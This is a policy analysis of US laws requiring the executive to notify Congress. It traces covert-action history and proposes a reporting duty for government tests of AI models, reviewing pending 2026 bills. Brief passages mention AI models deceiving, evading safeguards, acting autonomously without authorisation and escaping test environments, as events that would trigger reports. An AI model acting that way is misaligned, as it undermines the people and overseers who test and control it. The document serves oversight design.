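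| Reports on special access programmes (10 U.S.C. 119) | A planned change of classification or public release; formerly also yearly | Defense committees | 14 days before the change | Waiver: chairs and ranking members only; later notice in exceptional circumstances |
| Sensitive military cyber operation (10 U.S.C. 395) | The armed forces carry one out | Defense committees | 48 hours after the operation | Covert actions and agreed training exercises are exempt |
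| Use of a cyber weapon (10 U.S.C. 396) | The military uses an approved capability as a weapon | Defense committees | 48 hours after use | Same exemptions |
| Lethal or capture operation against a named person (10 U.S.C. 130f) | The armed forces carry one out | Defense committees | 48 hours after the operation | Does not require notice beforehand |

### From Hughes-Ryan to the 1980 Act

Until 1974 no law required a president to approve a covert action personally or to tell Congress about it. CIA directors gave a few committee leaders oral briefings, which were often short. After the press reported on the CIA's efforts to undermine Chile's elected government, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment in December 1974. It barred the CIA from spending money on covert operations unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate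 committees.

Under the amendment, a president could no longer plausibly deny knowing about an operation, and Congress had a legal right to hear about it. But the amendment didn't require a written finding or advance notice to Congress. Once both chambers had created intelligence committees, it required reports to go to as many as eight committees, which officials said was too many people to keep a secret.

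In April 1980 President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran until it was over. Most members reportedly accepted the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the decision reflected distrust of the committees. He suggested that a future president who feared leaks could tell a smaller group, so that at least someone in Congress would know.

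The law Congress passed later that year roughly matched that bargain. It repealed Hughes-Ryan, cut the recipients to the two intelligence committees and required notice before an operation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). It also created the Gang of Eight exception. Its sponsors intended the eight to decide when the full committees should be told, under procedures the committees would write. The committees' later rules don't appear to contain such procedures. According to members who took part, the executive branch insisted on the procedures that did exist.

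The 1980 Act gave Congress a much clearer right to advance notice, but within four years the Senate committee found that it had missed one of the most serious operations of the period.

### The mining of Nicaragua's harbours

In early 1984 the CIA mined several Nicaraguan harbours as part of its campaign against the Sandinista government. The mines damaged merchant ships from several countries. The intelligence committees already knew about the wider campaign, so the legal question was whether the agency had to tell them separately about the mines.

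The House committee learned of the mining on 31 January. The Senate committee heard on 8 March, when CIA director William Casey said in one sentence of a long briefing that magnetic mines had been placed at two harbours and an oil terminal. He didn't say in that sentence who had placed them. Most senators missed it or didn't realise that the CIA was directly responsible.

They found out in April, when the press reported the CIA's role. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chair of the committee and usually an ally of the agency, wrote Casey an angry letter calling the mining "an act of war" and asking how Congress could support the president's policy without knowing what he was doing. The Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the use of federal money for the mining. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's vice chair, announced his resignation from the post but withdrew it after Casey apologised.

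Casey's defenders could say that he had told the committee, and the sentence he used was true, but it left out what the senators most needed to know. A briefer who mentions something in passing also signals that it is minor. The two committees had the same legal rights, yet one heard roughly five weeks before the other. The 1980 Act gave them a right to information but set no standard for how clearly officials had to present it.

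In June Casey signed an agreement with Goldwater and Moynihan, later called the Casey Accords. He promised to tell the Senate committee in advance about important new activities under existing findings, including those that needed approval from the president or senior White House officials. The agreement formally closed the gap that the mining had exposed, but it depended on Casey's good faith, and there is little evidence that it changed his behaviour. By the following year officials were hiding a whole operation from both committees.

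### Iran-Contra and the 1991 Act

In 1985 the Reagan administration began secretly helping to sell American missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Members of the National Security Council staff, who work for the president in the White House, ran much of the operation. They diverted some of the profits to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels to whom Congress had restricted aid.

The CIA helped with a missile shipment in November 1985 before the president had signed a finding covering it. On 5 December Reagan signed one that purported to approve the agency's help retroactively. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later destroyed the signed copy because he thought it would embarrass the president. Another finding, dated 17 January 1986, authorised more arms sales and directed William Casey, the head of the CIA, not to inform Congress until the president told him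 to.

The committees learned of the sales in November 1986, about ten months after the January finding, once a Lebanese magazine had exposed them. The 1980 Act had required the president to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" if he gave no prior notice, and the administration's lawyers argued that he had not broken it.

Congress responded with a statute that became law in August 1991, and most of its main provisions addressed something officials had done in the Iran-Contra affair. Findings now had to be in writing, could not be retroactive and could not authorise a breach of any statute. The rules covered every "entity" of the government, which made it hard to argue that White House staff were exempt. Each finding had to disclose any planned use of third parties, such as the arms dealers and foreign governments in the Iran operation. The Act also gave covert action its first statutory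 definition and codified a version of the Casey Accords by creating a duty to report significant undertakings.

The Act's conference report was also meant to narrow the Gang of Eight exception. It confined the exception to actions of such "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know, and it said the executive branch was expected to limit knowledge among its own staff in the same way. This expectation is only in the report, so the Act doesn't bind the president to it.

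The evidence that reporting improved is mixed. No new retroactive finding like Reagan's has become public since 1991, which suggests the ban works, although outsiders rarely see findings. The record on keeping the committees informed is worse. In 1995 the CIA acknowledged that it had failed to tell them about serious allegations against one of its sources in Guatemala. In June 2009 CIA director Leon Panetta told them about a counterterrorism programme that the agency had kept from them for nearly eight years. Agency officials said it had never become fully operational. If so, the case shows how an agency can avoid a notification duty by deciding that a programme is not yet far enough along to report.

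### The 2010 changes

By 2009 many members of Congress, especially Democrats, believed that the Bush administration had used small briefings to avoid real oversight of activities such as the CIA's interrogations and the surveillance programme that followed the September 2001 attacks. The House Intelligence Committee voted to abolish the Gang of Eight exception and let the committees write their own rules for restricted briefings. The Obama administration strongly objected, and the president's advisers said they would recommend a veto if the proposal stayed in the bill.

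The House eventually accepted the Senate's milder version, which became law in October 2010. Its main changes were:

- notice of findings and of significant changes must be in writing, as must the reasons for limiting notice to the Gang of Eight;
- the president must review each restriction every 180 days;
- every member of the intelligence committees must hear that a restricted notice has taken place and receive a general description of it;
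- the president must keep a record of which members heard and on what date;
- agencies must give the committees the legal basis for a covert action if they ask for it.

The Act also listed six factors for deciding whether something is a "significant undertaking", including a significant risk of loss of life and of serious diplomatic damage. The mining of the harbours 26 years earlier would almost certainly have qualified.

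The most important gap the Act closed was that members of an intelligence committee might not know a restricted briefing had taken place. A member who knows can ask the chair about it, press for wider access or vote against the budget. But the general description must be consistent with the reasons for secrecy, so it may contain very little. Under the statute, the new statement of reasons after 180 days goes only to the Gang of Eight, although the Congressional Research Service said in 2013 that it went to all committee members.

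It is unclear whether presidents have followed these rules. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service did not know whether they had used restricted notice only for the kind of action Congress intended, whether they had always given their reasons, or whether the Gang of Eight had ever decided to tell the full committees. Investigators could check some of this against the dated list of recipients that the 2010 Act requires, but the president keeps that list.

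### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces entered Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, said officials had not told the Gang of Eight beforehand, according to Semafor's *How Trump kept Republicans behind his Maduro campaign*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Cabinet secretaries had given 23 briefings on the wider campaign over four months. Semafor describes the briefings as efforts to win over sceptical Republicans.

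Rubio argued that the raid depended on conditions that officials had to check each night, so he couldn't call members to say that it might happen sometime in the next 15 days. Notice would have endangered the mission, he said in remarks quoted in TheWrap's *Trump Shares Maduro Capture Photos*. Trump added that "Congress has a tendency to leak". Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Fox News that withholding notice was probably one reason the plan didn't leak during the four days officials waited for good weather, as Mosack (2026) reported in *Secy. Rubio*.

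The administration may not have broken the notification statutes. Trump announced the raid himself, so it wasn't legally a covert action, and the rule for capture operations allows notification up to 48 hours afterwards. Rubio said officials told legislators immediately after the raid. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 does require the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, but the administration presented the raid as support for an arrest. Cotton similarly compared it to an FBI arrest in the United States.

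The administration gave more notice before its strikes on Iran on 28 February. *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (KIOS, 2026) cites a US official who said that Rubio had briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour that Tuesday and called them shortly before the attack, reaching seven of the eight. The armed services committees were notified only after the strikes had begun. Schumer complained that the administration still hadn't given Congress critical details about the scope and immediacy of the threat.

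The two cases show that advance notice to Congress depends heavily on the president's choice. Both were military operations that the government acknowledged, but the Gang of Eight heard days ahead that action was possible in one and apparently heard nothing in the other. Even an hour-long briefing for eight people gave most of Congress no chance to question the plan. In 1984, Goldwater protested when a president of his own party told his committee too little, whereas Cotton defended a president of his own party who gave no notice at all.

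### Do wider briefings cause leaks?

The executive branch's main argument for late or limited notice is that each additional person who knows a secret adds some risk of disclosure. Legislators sometimes disclose secrets. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after he let a reporter see an unreleased draft of its report on the Iran affair. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli, a member of the House committee, revealed the CIA's link to the Guatemalan officer. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so the government can't deter them in quite the same way it deters its own employees.

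Withholding information from Congress doesn't guarantee that it stays secret. The Iran arms sales became public even though the committees knew nothing about them. Iranian officials, Israeli officials and private arms dealers all knew, and any of them could have disclosed the sales. Oliver North, the White House aide who ran much of the operation, told Congress in 1987 that its leaks had justified the secrecy. As an example, he cited leaked details about the interception of a hijackers' plane. *Newsweek* then reported that North himself had been a source for its story about the interception.

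These cases don't show which branch leaks more. Nobody has a complete count, because most leakers remain anonymous and officials have reason to blame someone else. Cotton's argument has a similar weakness, since an operation that stayed secret without notice might also have stayed secret with it. The Iran strikes offer a partial comparison. The Gang of Eight knew beforehand that an attack was possible, and the attack still went ahead, but the possibility of American military action was already public by then.

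The expectation that Congress set out in 1991 is a better test of any particular claim. Telling eight legislators adds relatively little risk if hundreds of officials and contractors already know about an operation, but the president has a stronger case for withholding notice if only a dozen people know. A committee can ask how many people in the executive branch and how many at outside companies have access, and an agency that can't answer has a weak argument that eight more would be too many.

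The argument also depends on timing. Rubio feared a leak in the days before a raid, when a warning to Maduro could have led to deaths. That danger passed once the raid was over, and a risk that brief can't justify ten months of silence about arms sales, or nearly eight years about a counterterrorism programme. Sources in a continuing programme may need protection for much longer, but the government can often protect them by telling the committees that the programme exists and leaving names and methods out of the briefing.

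### The president's constitutional claim

Presidents have also argued that Congress can't require notice in every case. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives him a leading role in foreign affairs. They argue that he must therefore be able to keep an operation secret when disclosure would defeat it, and that a law taking away this power would be unconstitutional.

To defend the secrecy of the arms sales to Iran, the Justice Department concluded in December 1986 that the words "in a timely fashion" left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress. It drew on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 decision in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in its foreign relations.

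The claim is strongest for a short delay during a dangerous operation and much weaker as a general rule. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to spend money and to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress can't use either sensibly if it doesn't know what the money is for. A duty to give notice intrudes on the president much less than a duty to obtain approval, which the covert action statute doesn't impose. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court also declined to read the 1936 decision as giving the president unbounded power over foreign affairs, and said that decision had not freed him from ordinary laws passed by Congress.

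No court has decided whether a president may withhold notice of a covert action. A case would be hard to bring, since members of Congress may not learn of the action in time and courts are reluctant to hear suits by individual legislators. The Congressional Research Service reads the statute as recognising that the president has constitutional authority to withhold prior notice. But the legislators who wrote the 1991 Act took no position on whether the president has that authority, and said that only the courts could settle the question.

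In 1988 the Senate voted 71 to 19 to require notice of every covert action within 48 hours of its approval, but the bill never became law. The following year President George H. W. Bush wrote to the intelligence committees that, in the rare cases when he gave no prior notice, he expected to tell them within "a few days", and that he would be relying on his constitutional powers if he waited longer. The 1991 Act kept the phrase "in a timely fashion", and the statute still sets no fixed deadline.

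## Writing a duty to notify Congress about AI capabilities

No existing notification law clearly covers a government test of a company's AI model, so Congress would have to write a new duty to be sure of hearing about such tests. Drafters would need to choose which event triggers a report, which official must make it, and the deadline. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 make some of these choices, but mostly for the government's own use of AI.

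### Why covert action law does not reach an AI test

A test of a company's model is not a covert action, because it doesn't influence anything abroad and the company knows who is doing the testing. The covert action statute also excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, so it probably wouldn't cover the test even if officials wanted to use the result against foreign targets.

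The wider duty to report intelligence activities fits NSA testing better, because the testers learn something about what foreign hackers could do with the model. But officials can argue that the model's maker consented and that they are collecting nothing about any foreign country.

Section 609 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Republican members who defended the change wanted to keep intelligence agencies out of purely domestic work, and they did not mention AI tests. But an agency lawyer could cite the new definition to justify not reporting a test of an American model.

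Existing law is more likely to cover what an agency later does with the model than the test itself. If the military used the model to break into a foreign network, for example, the 48-hour rule for sensitive cyber operations might apply. The defense committees could then learn about the operation without having heard about the test that showed the model could do it. They might have wanted the test result months earlier, when the company was deciding whether to release the model.

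### Deeks's proposal

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Ashley Deeks proposed a law on the government's riskiest AI tools that would borrow from the covert action statute. Deeks is a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer.

Under her proposal, Congress would first define which tools are high-risk. She suggests covering any tool that carries a significant risk of killing people, or whose exposure could foreseeably and seriously harm American diplomacy or military ties. Her examples include tools that could start an armed conflict on their own and tools that lead directly to decisions to detain people.

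Before an agency used such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination". It would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that the use was lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. The president would then notify certain committees within a short period and keep them informed about the tool's use, including significant failures and changes. Deeks expects officials from several agencies to draft and review the determinations, as administrations have done with covert action findings.

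Deeks developed the idea in *The Double Black Box* (2025), a book about the use of hard-to-understand AI systems by agencies that already work in secret. According to a Lawfare review, the book also proposes notifying Congress of certain national security AI decisions, as the War Powers Resolution does for military action. A Just Security piece with the same title presents the statute as one of several checks that Congress and others could apply. More recently, Deeks has argued that people agree more easily on procedures than on substantive limits, according to Carnegie Mellon University. That is probably true of Congress, where members who disagree about autonomous weapons might still agree that a senior official should have to approve them.

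The proposal would be most useful for establishing responsibility. A president who has signed a determination can't later claim not to have known about the tool, and investigators can compare the dated document with what officials told the committees. But the proposal has some weaknesses as a way of informing Congress about AI capabilities.

The main limitation of Deeks's proposal is that it covers only tools the government uses. Suppose the NSA found that a company's model could break into power grids. That discovery would not require a determination unless an agency planned to use the model. Deeks did not set out to solve this problem, so the limitation is more a reason to add to her proposal than an objection to it.

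Agencies could also argue that a tool falls outside the definition. Several of Deeks's examples concern tools that act autonomously, and an agency could avoid matching them by keeping an operator who approves nearly everything the tool recommends. Her general test is better because it depends on the risk of death or diplomatic damage, whether or not a person approves the tool's actions. But the agency would still assess that risk itself, as the Defense Department does under the cyber operations rule.

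The president's time is also limited. Presidents approve covert actions one by one, but a software supplier may update a model every few weeks. If every update needed a new presidential determination, the signature would soon become a formality. If no update did, a determination could stay in force long after the tool had changed. Deeks suggests that Cabinet-level officials could instead sign for their own agencies and report to the committees that oversee them. That seems more workable for all but the most dangerous uses, though it gives up some of the political accountability that makes the covert action model attractive.

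Finally, a statute copied from covert action law could copy its loopholes. Deeks does not say how long the "short period" for notice should be. Given how presidents have read "in a timely fashion", drafters would need to write a numerical deadline into the text.

### Choosing the trigger

For tests of commercial models, Congress could attach the duty to any of four events. The numbers of notices below are rough guesses.

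| Trigger | Who would know | How to avoid it | Likely number of notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a classified threshold | NSA testers and the NSA's director | Raise the threshold, delay the formal decision or test with little elicitation | A few a year at first, then more as ordinary models catch up |
| An agency deploys a novel use of AI | The office that runs the system and the agency's AI officials | Describe existing uses so broadly that little counts as new, or call the deployment a pilot | Dozens a year or more |
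| Testers stop a test, or a safeguard fails | The testers and the developer's safety staff | Call the stop a pause, or the failure minor | Hundreds if every jailbreak counts, and few if only serious failures do |
| A company releases a model against testers' advice | The testers and the developer | Give the advice orally or not at all, or release before the tests end | None in most years |

The threshold would be the easiest trigger to write into law, because Executive Order 14409 already has the NSA's director decide whether each model crosses it. A statute could require the director to put each decision in writing and send the committees a copy. CAISI had completed only a few dozen evaluations by May 2026, so even a duty to report every government test should produce few enough reports for a committee to read.

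The officials who set the threshold would control when the duty applies. If they raised it, the notices would stop, and a committee might conclude that models had become safer. The law should therefore require notice of any change to the threshold. It could also require test results for models that fell just short, since a small change in elicitation might have put them over it.

Drafters must also decide when the notice period begins. The intelligence agencies' 14-day period for written notice begins only when an agency makes a final decision that an activity is reportable. A better rule for AI would start the period when testers first record a result above the threshold, even if the director has not yet ruled on it. The agency could describe the result as provisional in the notice and correct it later.

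A stopped test or a failed safeguard could give the earliest warning of trouble, but this trigger is also the most likely to change how people behave. Testers who know that every failure will be reported to Congress may record fewer of them, and a company that fears a hearing may decline the next voluntary test. The law could reduce both problems by covering only severe failures, such as those that gave a model access to systems outside the test or let users obtain help the developer had classed as dangerous.

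A notice that a company had released a model against testers' advice would be rare, but a committee could act on it at once by calling the testers and the company to explain their disagreement. This trigger works only if testers have to write down a recommendation. Because notices would be rare, the committee also needs a way to tell whether no such release happened or one was hidden. It could require a signed statement every quarter that none had occurred. If the statement was false, investigators would have a specific claim to examine, which is easier to pursue than a missing notice.

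Because agencies can plan novel uses and there may be many of them, a regular report covering them all makes more sense than a separate letter for each. The other three events are rarer and more urgent, so each would justify its own notice within days.

The duty could fall on companies as well as officials, since the developer often knows about a failure first. A duty on companies would matter more since November 2026, when President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work and to work with the White House on those requests, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A company that now hesitates to answer a committee's question would have a firmer basis for answering if a statute required it to.

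### What S. 4615 would require

S. 4615 devotes a title to AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill 14 to 3 on 20 May 2026, and its vice chair said the bill would strengthen oversight of the intelligence agencies' use of AI (Sen. Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

Section 705 comes closest to a general notification duty. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the Director of National Intelligence would send the intelligence committees a classified report 90 days after the bill became law and every 180 days after that. Each report would cover any novel use of AI that an intelligence agency was considering for the following year. A use is novel if it meets one of three conditions:

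- the capability has not appeared in the agency's inventory of AI uses;
- the use breaks a restriction in that inventory;
- the use counts as "high-impact" under executive branch policy.

The report would have to describe the risks, the safeguards, any tests of the proposed use, and any tests still needed. It would also have to state whether the agencies had the resources for those remaining tests. These requirements are useful because a committee that knows which tests an agency has skipped can ask about them before the agency depends on the system.

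The committee's summary describes these as reports "in advance of" deployment, but the text doesn't prevent an agency from deploying a use it has not yet reported. Suppose an agency thought of a new use a week after one report and deployed it three months later. When the next report came due, the agency would no longer be "considering" the use, so on a literal reading it might never have to report it. The general duty to keep the committees informed might cover such uses, but drafters could cover them more reliably by requiring each report to include uses begun since the last one.

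Executive officials also write the policy that defines "high-impact" and the guidance for the inventories, so they could narrow what counts as novel without asking Congress. The section expires on 1 October 2032. A similar expiry clause ended the yearly reports on military special access programmes, whether or not they were still useful.

Section 702 concerns AI that helps produce intelligence for lethal targeting. The Director of National Intelligence would review the agencies' policies within 60 days and their working methods within 90, then report to the committees within 180 days. The report would identify the AI tools and explain how much autonomy they have, whether a person must check their output, and whether users learn what the tools can't do. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, would separately study how frontier models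 could cause targeting errors. That study could be the most informative part, but the list of what the report must contain does not mention it, so the committees might have to ask for it.

Under section 704, the NSA's AI security centre would offer outside researchers a secure place to test companies' models before deployment, with the companies' consent. The NSA could restrict what researchers publish only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information, which is more open than the current federal review. The NSA's director would have to share guidance from such tests with the developers, but the section does not require the director to share anything with Congress.

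Section 709 has the strongest timing rule in the title. The president and the intelligence committees would receive a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The same rule would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The committee argued that one bad export decision could weaken American military and intelligence advantages for years, and said it knew of no formal process that guaranteed such an assessment.

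The assessment would mostly concern the country receiving the technology, including its export controls and its ties to China and Russia. The section doesn't require it to cover how dangerous the exported model is or how it performed in government tests. The section also applies only when Commerce grants a licence, so it would not have applied in June, when the department cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, and apparently not when it lifted those controls either. A separate assessment for every licence could also create a lot of paperwork, and a 90-day wait could be costly for exporters. Drafters could reduce both burdens by allowing one assessment for a group of similar licences.

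Section 710 covers the process agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a security flaw or keep it secret for their own operations. The NSA's director would report on whether that process can handle flaws in AI systems, and would brief the committees within 90 days on how many flaws AI systems were finding in other software. Members could learn more about cyber capability from this briefing than from anything else in the title. If AI systems had found 50 serious flaws one year and 5,000 the next, members could see that something had changed without understanding a benchmark. But they can't see a trend from one briefing, and the count would not show which company's model found the flaws.

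### What S. 4615 leaves out

The bill contains no general duty to report the results of government tests on commercial models. Section 705 covers tests only when they relate to an agency's own planned use. Section 708 comes a little closer, because it provides for experiments in which researchers use frontier models to look for weaknesses in intelligence agencies' systems and then for a briefing to the committees. But this is a single research programme on the agencies' own defences, so its findings might not include how each model performed or whether it was safe to release.

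The bill also doesn't require anyone to report a stopped test. Section 703 would create a process for tracking security incidents that affect the agencies' AI systems, but no one would have to send the results to Congress. A committee could ask for the records once they exist, which is a modest improvement.

Elsewhere, the same bill would give the Director of National Intelligence 48 hours to notify the committees of a decision to restrict intelligence support to Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan. The bill could have set a similar deadline for a decision that an AI model had crossed the cyber threshold. Timing may explain the omissions, since the committee approved the text before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the federal review. The Senate could still add a notification duty on the floor or in negotiations with the House.

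Section 616, by contrast, would repeal or trim 18 sets of existing requirements, many of them for reports and briefings, that the Senate Intelligence Committee calls unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. They include briefings on a technology innovation unit and a report on exemptions from cybersecurity rules for national security systems, but no report on AI tests.

There is a reasonable case for repealing some reporting requirements, because every report takes staff time to write and a report nobody reads can make oversight look better than it is. The repeals are also a reason to keep any new AI duty small. A short notice with a score, a threshold and a date is less likely to be repealed than a long annual report.

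In his dissent, Senator Ron Wyden called the bill a "dramatic retreat" from years of oversight, but his objections concerned other parts of it, such as the loss of Senate confirmation for several senior posts. He also complained that the chair had refused a vote on his two amendments to the classified annex. This matters for drafting an AI duty because a committee can receive the right information and still prevent its members from debating it.

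### Three other approaches

Section 5 of the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill from the Democratic U.S. senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require safeguard failures to be reported to Congress. Companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department would have to report thefts of model weights, compromised supply chains and tampering within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior" such as deception, evading safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

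Congress would therefore hear about a model's dangerous behaviour within about two weeks of its discovery. The State Department learned of the first visa application from an Anthropic model about five months late. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered that episode, because it applies only to behaviour that poses a "significant risk" to national security or the department. A company with no relevant defence contract would have no duty to report.

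The same bill would require notice to those committees 15 days before the military first deployed AI for a category of high-consequence use, such as support for lethal targeting or for cyber operations against outside systems. A senior official would have to approve the use in writing, much as in Deeks's Cabinet-level alternative. In extraordinary circumstances the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment.

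The word "category" leaves a large gap in the bill, because once the department had notified Congress about AI support for cyber operations, it could apparently replace the model with a far more capable one without sending another notice. The bill also exempts tests and experiments in controlled settings from its definition of deployment. In the incident rules, the deadline for notifying Congress mistakenly refers to reports under the subsection on guidance instead of the one on company reports. Agency lawyers have taken advantage of smaller ambiguities, though Congress could easily fix this one.

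In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing compulsory. It would set up a programme at the Energy Department, bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Testers would have less reason to soften their findings, because an unhappy developer could not quit the programme and keep deploying its systems. But the bill's main report to Congress would be a plan for long-term federal oversight, so it would still be useful to add a duty to send Congress each model's results.

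Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed amending the House defence bill to require reports on artificial general intelligence. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), defines this as AI systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of fields. The Defense Department would define levels of such AI, run exercises on possible crises and plan its response. It would report to the armed services committees after 180 days, again 180 days later and then every year.

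Those reports would help members prepare for a future emergency, and a common set of levels could make later briefings easier to compare. But the required classified annex focuses on Chinese military AI, so the committees could know more about Chinese systems than about an American model that NSA staff had tested the month before.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

S. 4615 cleared its committee, and a September copy of the bill's record, LegiScan's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists no action after the committee report of 5 August. The House Intelligence Committee passed its own version behind closed doors in July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not become law either, and AI testing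 remained voluntary.

Congress passed the intelligence acts for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025 as parts of larger defence acts, so whether S. 4615 passes probably depends on the defence bill. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a final version of that bill, and its future was uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected it to "get resolved at the same time" as defence spending, so the AI provisions were in effect waiting for an agreement on the military budget. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will decide which to take up again.

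### How often to report

The AI provisions in the pending bills use reporting intervals from 48 hours to a year. One way to judge an interval is by how much AI might improve before the next report.

A common measure of capability is task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. If this length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/4</sup> in *m* months. The last column below applies this to a model whose task length is four hours today.

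| Interval | Where it appears | Growth in task length | A four-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Notice before military deployment (S. 4656, Gillibrand's bill) | 1.1 times | 4.4 hours |
| 30 days | Longest early access under Executive Order 14409 | 1.2 times | 4.7 hours |
| 3 months | A quarterly report | 1.7 times | 6.7 hours |
| 180 days | Reports on novel uses (S. 4615) | 2.8 times | 11 hours |
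| 1 year | Later reports under Harrigan's amendment | 8 times | 32 hours |

At this pace, a member relying on a year-old report would think the best models could do half a day's work when they could do about four working days' worth. A six-month-old report would be off by a factor of nearly three. Quarterly reports would keep the error below a factor of two, and that frequency seems a reasonable minimum for a committee that oversees AI testing. If the doubling took eight months instead, reports every six months would be about as accurate.

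Some notices should arrive within days because a company can release a model a few weeks after the government tests it. A committee that learns the test result from the next quarterly report can no longer influence the release. Capability growth alone doesn't explain such a short deadline, since the length of tasks AI can complete would increase by only about a fifth in a month.

The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but capabilities often jump when a company finishes a new model. A quarterly report might arrive the day before such a jump, which is another reason to combine regular reports with notices about particular events.

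Task length leaves out much of what a legislator needs to know. A model that completes half of its eight-hour tasks may still fail too often for a military operation but be useful to a criminal who can easily try again. The measure also depends on the chosen tasks, so rapid progress in programming may be little evidence of progress in biology. Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to task length. A small improvement could let a model complete the last step of a cyberattack for the first time, while a much larger one might mostly help it write longer programs.

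## Who is in the room, and how the rest of Congress learns

A deadline can get information to Congress in time, but whether anyone can use it depends largely on who receives it. A member who hears a true account of a secret programme may not know enough to judge it, and officials may forbid her to ask anyone who does. She also can't do much alone, because Congress acts by majority vote and her colleagues don't know what she knows. Both problems arose with the surveillance that began after the September 2001 attacks.

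### The secret surveillance programme, 2001 to 2007

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept, inside the United States, phone calls and internet messages that appeared to have one end abroad and to involve a member of al-Qaeda or an allied group. The agency could also collect metadata in bulk, such as phone numbers, email addresses and call times. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required a secret court to approve such interception, but the NSA acted without its approval. This account comes from *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* by Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014). They had worked for Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, and relied partly on his recollections, so they may present him favourably.

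According to their memo, officials widened the circle in Congress slowly:

| Date | Who had access |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | The chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, four people in all |
| By the end of 2002 | Also the chair and ranking member of the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee |
| March 2004 | The whole Gang of Eight, at an emergency briefing |
| March 2006 | Also a seven-member subcommittee of the Senate Intelligence Committee |
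| May 2006 | Every member of that committee and three staff, though members still disputed how much they could see |
| October 2007 | The committee also received the president's authorisations and the Justice Department's legal opinions |

The NSA was less restrictive with its own staff. After the president signed the first authorisation, NSA director Michael Hayden gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room and explained it to them, according to a July 2009 joint report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) and four other internal watchdogs. That was about 20 people for every legislator at the first briefing. Telling the rest of the two committees would have added roughly 30 people, a real but comparatively modest risk.

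In October 2002 Hayden appeared at a public hearing of both intelligence committees and urged members to ask their constituents where the line between security and liberty should be. Thirteen of the 15 senators and 18 of the 20 representatives on those committees didn't know that his agency had been running the programme for a year, so they couldn't have known how urgent the question was.

### Rockefeller's letter

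Rockefeller became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003 and heard about the programme that month. After a second briefing, on 17 July, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that the activities raised "profound oversight issues". He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel on his own. He therefore felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, "much less endorse" it.

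Rockefeller wrote the letter by hand. Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter* attributes this to the secrecy rules, under which even a typist couldn't know what the meeting was about. Journalist James Risen later reported that administration officials had told Rockefeller to write it himself. Before sending it, Rockefeller consulted the committee's minority staff director but couldn't tell him what the briefing had covered. He kept a copy of the letter, and Cheney never replied.

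Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, days after *The New York Times* revealed the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, criticised Rockefeller in a statement quoted by *The Washington Times* (2005), saying that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools".

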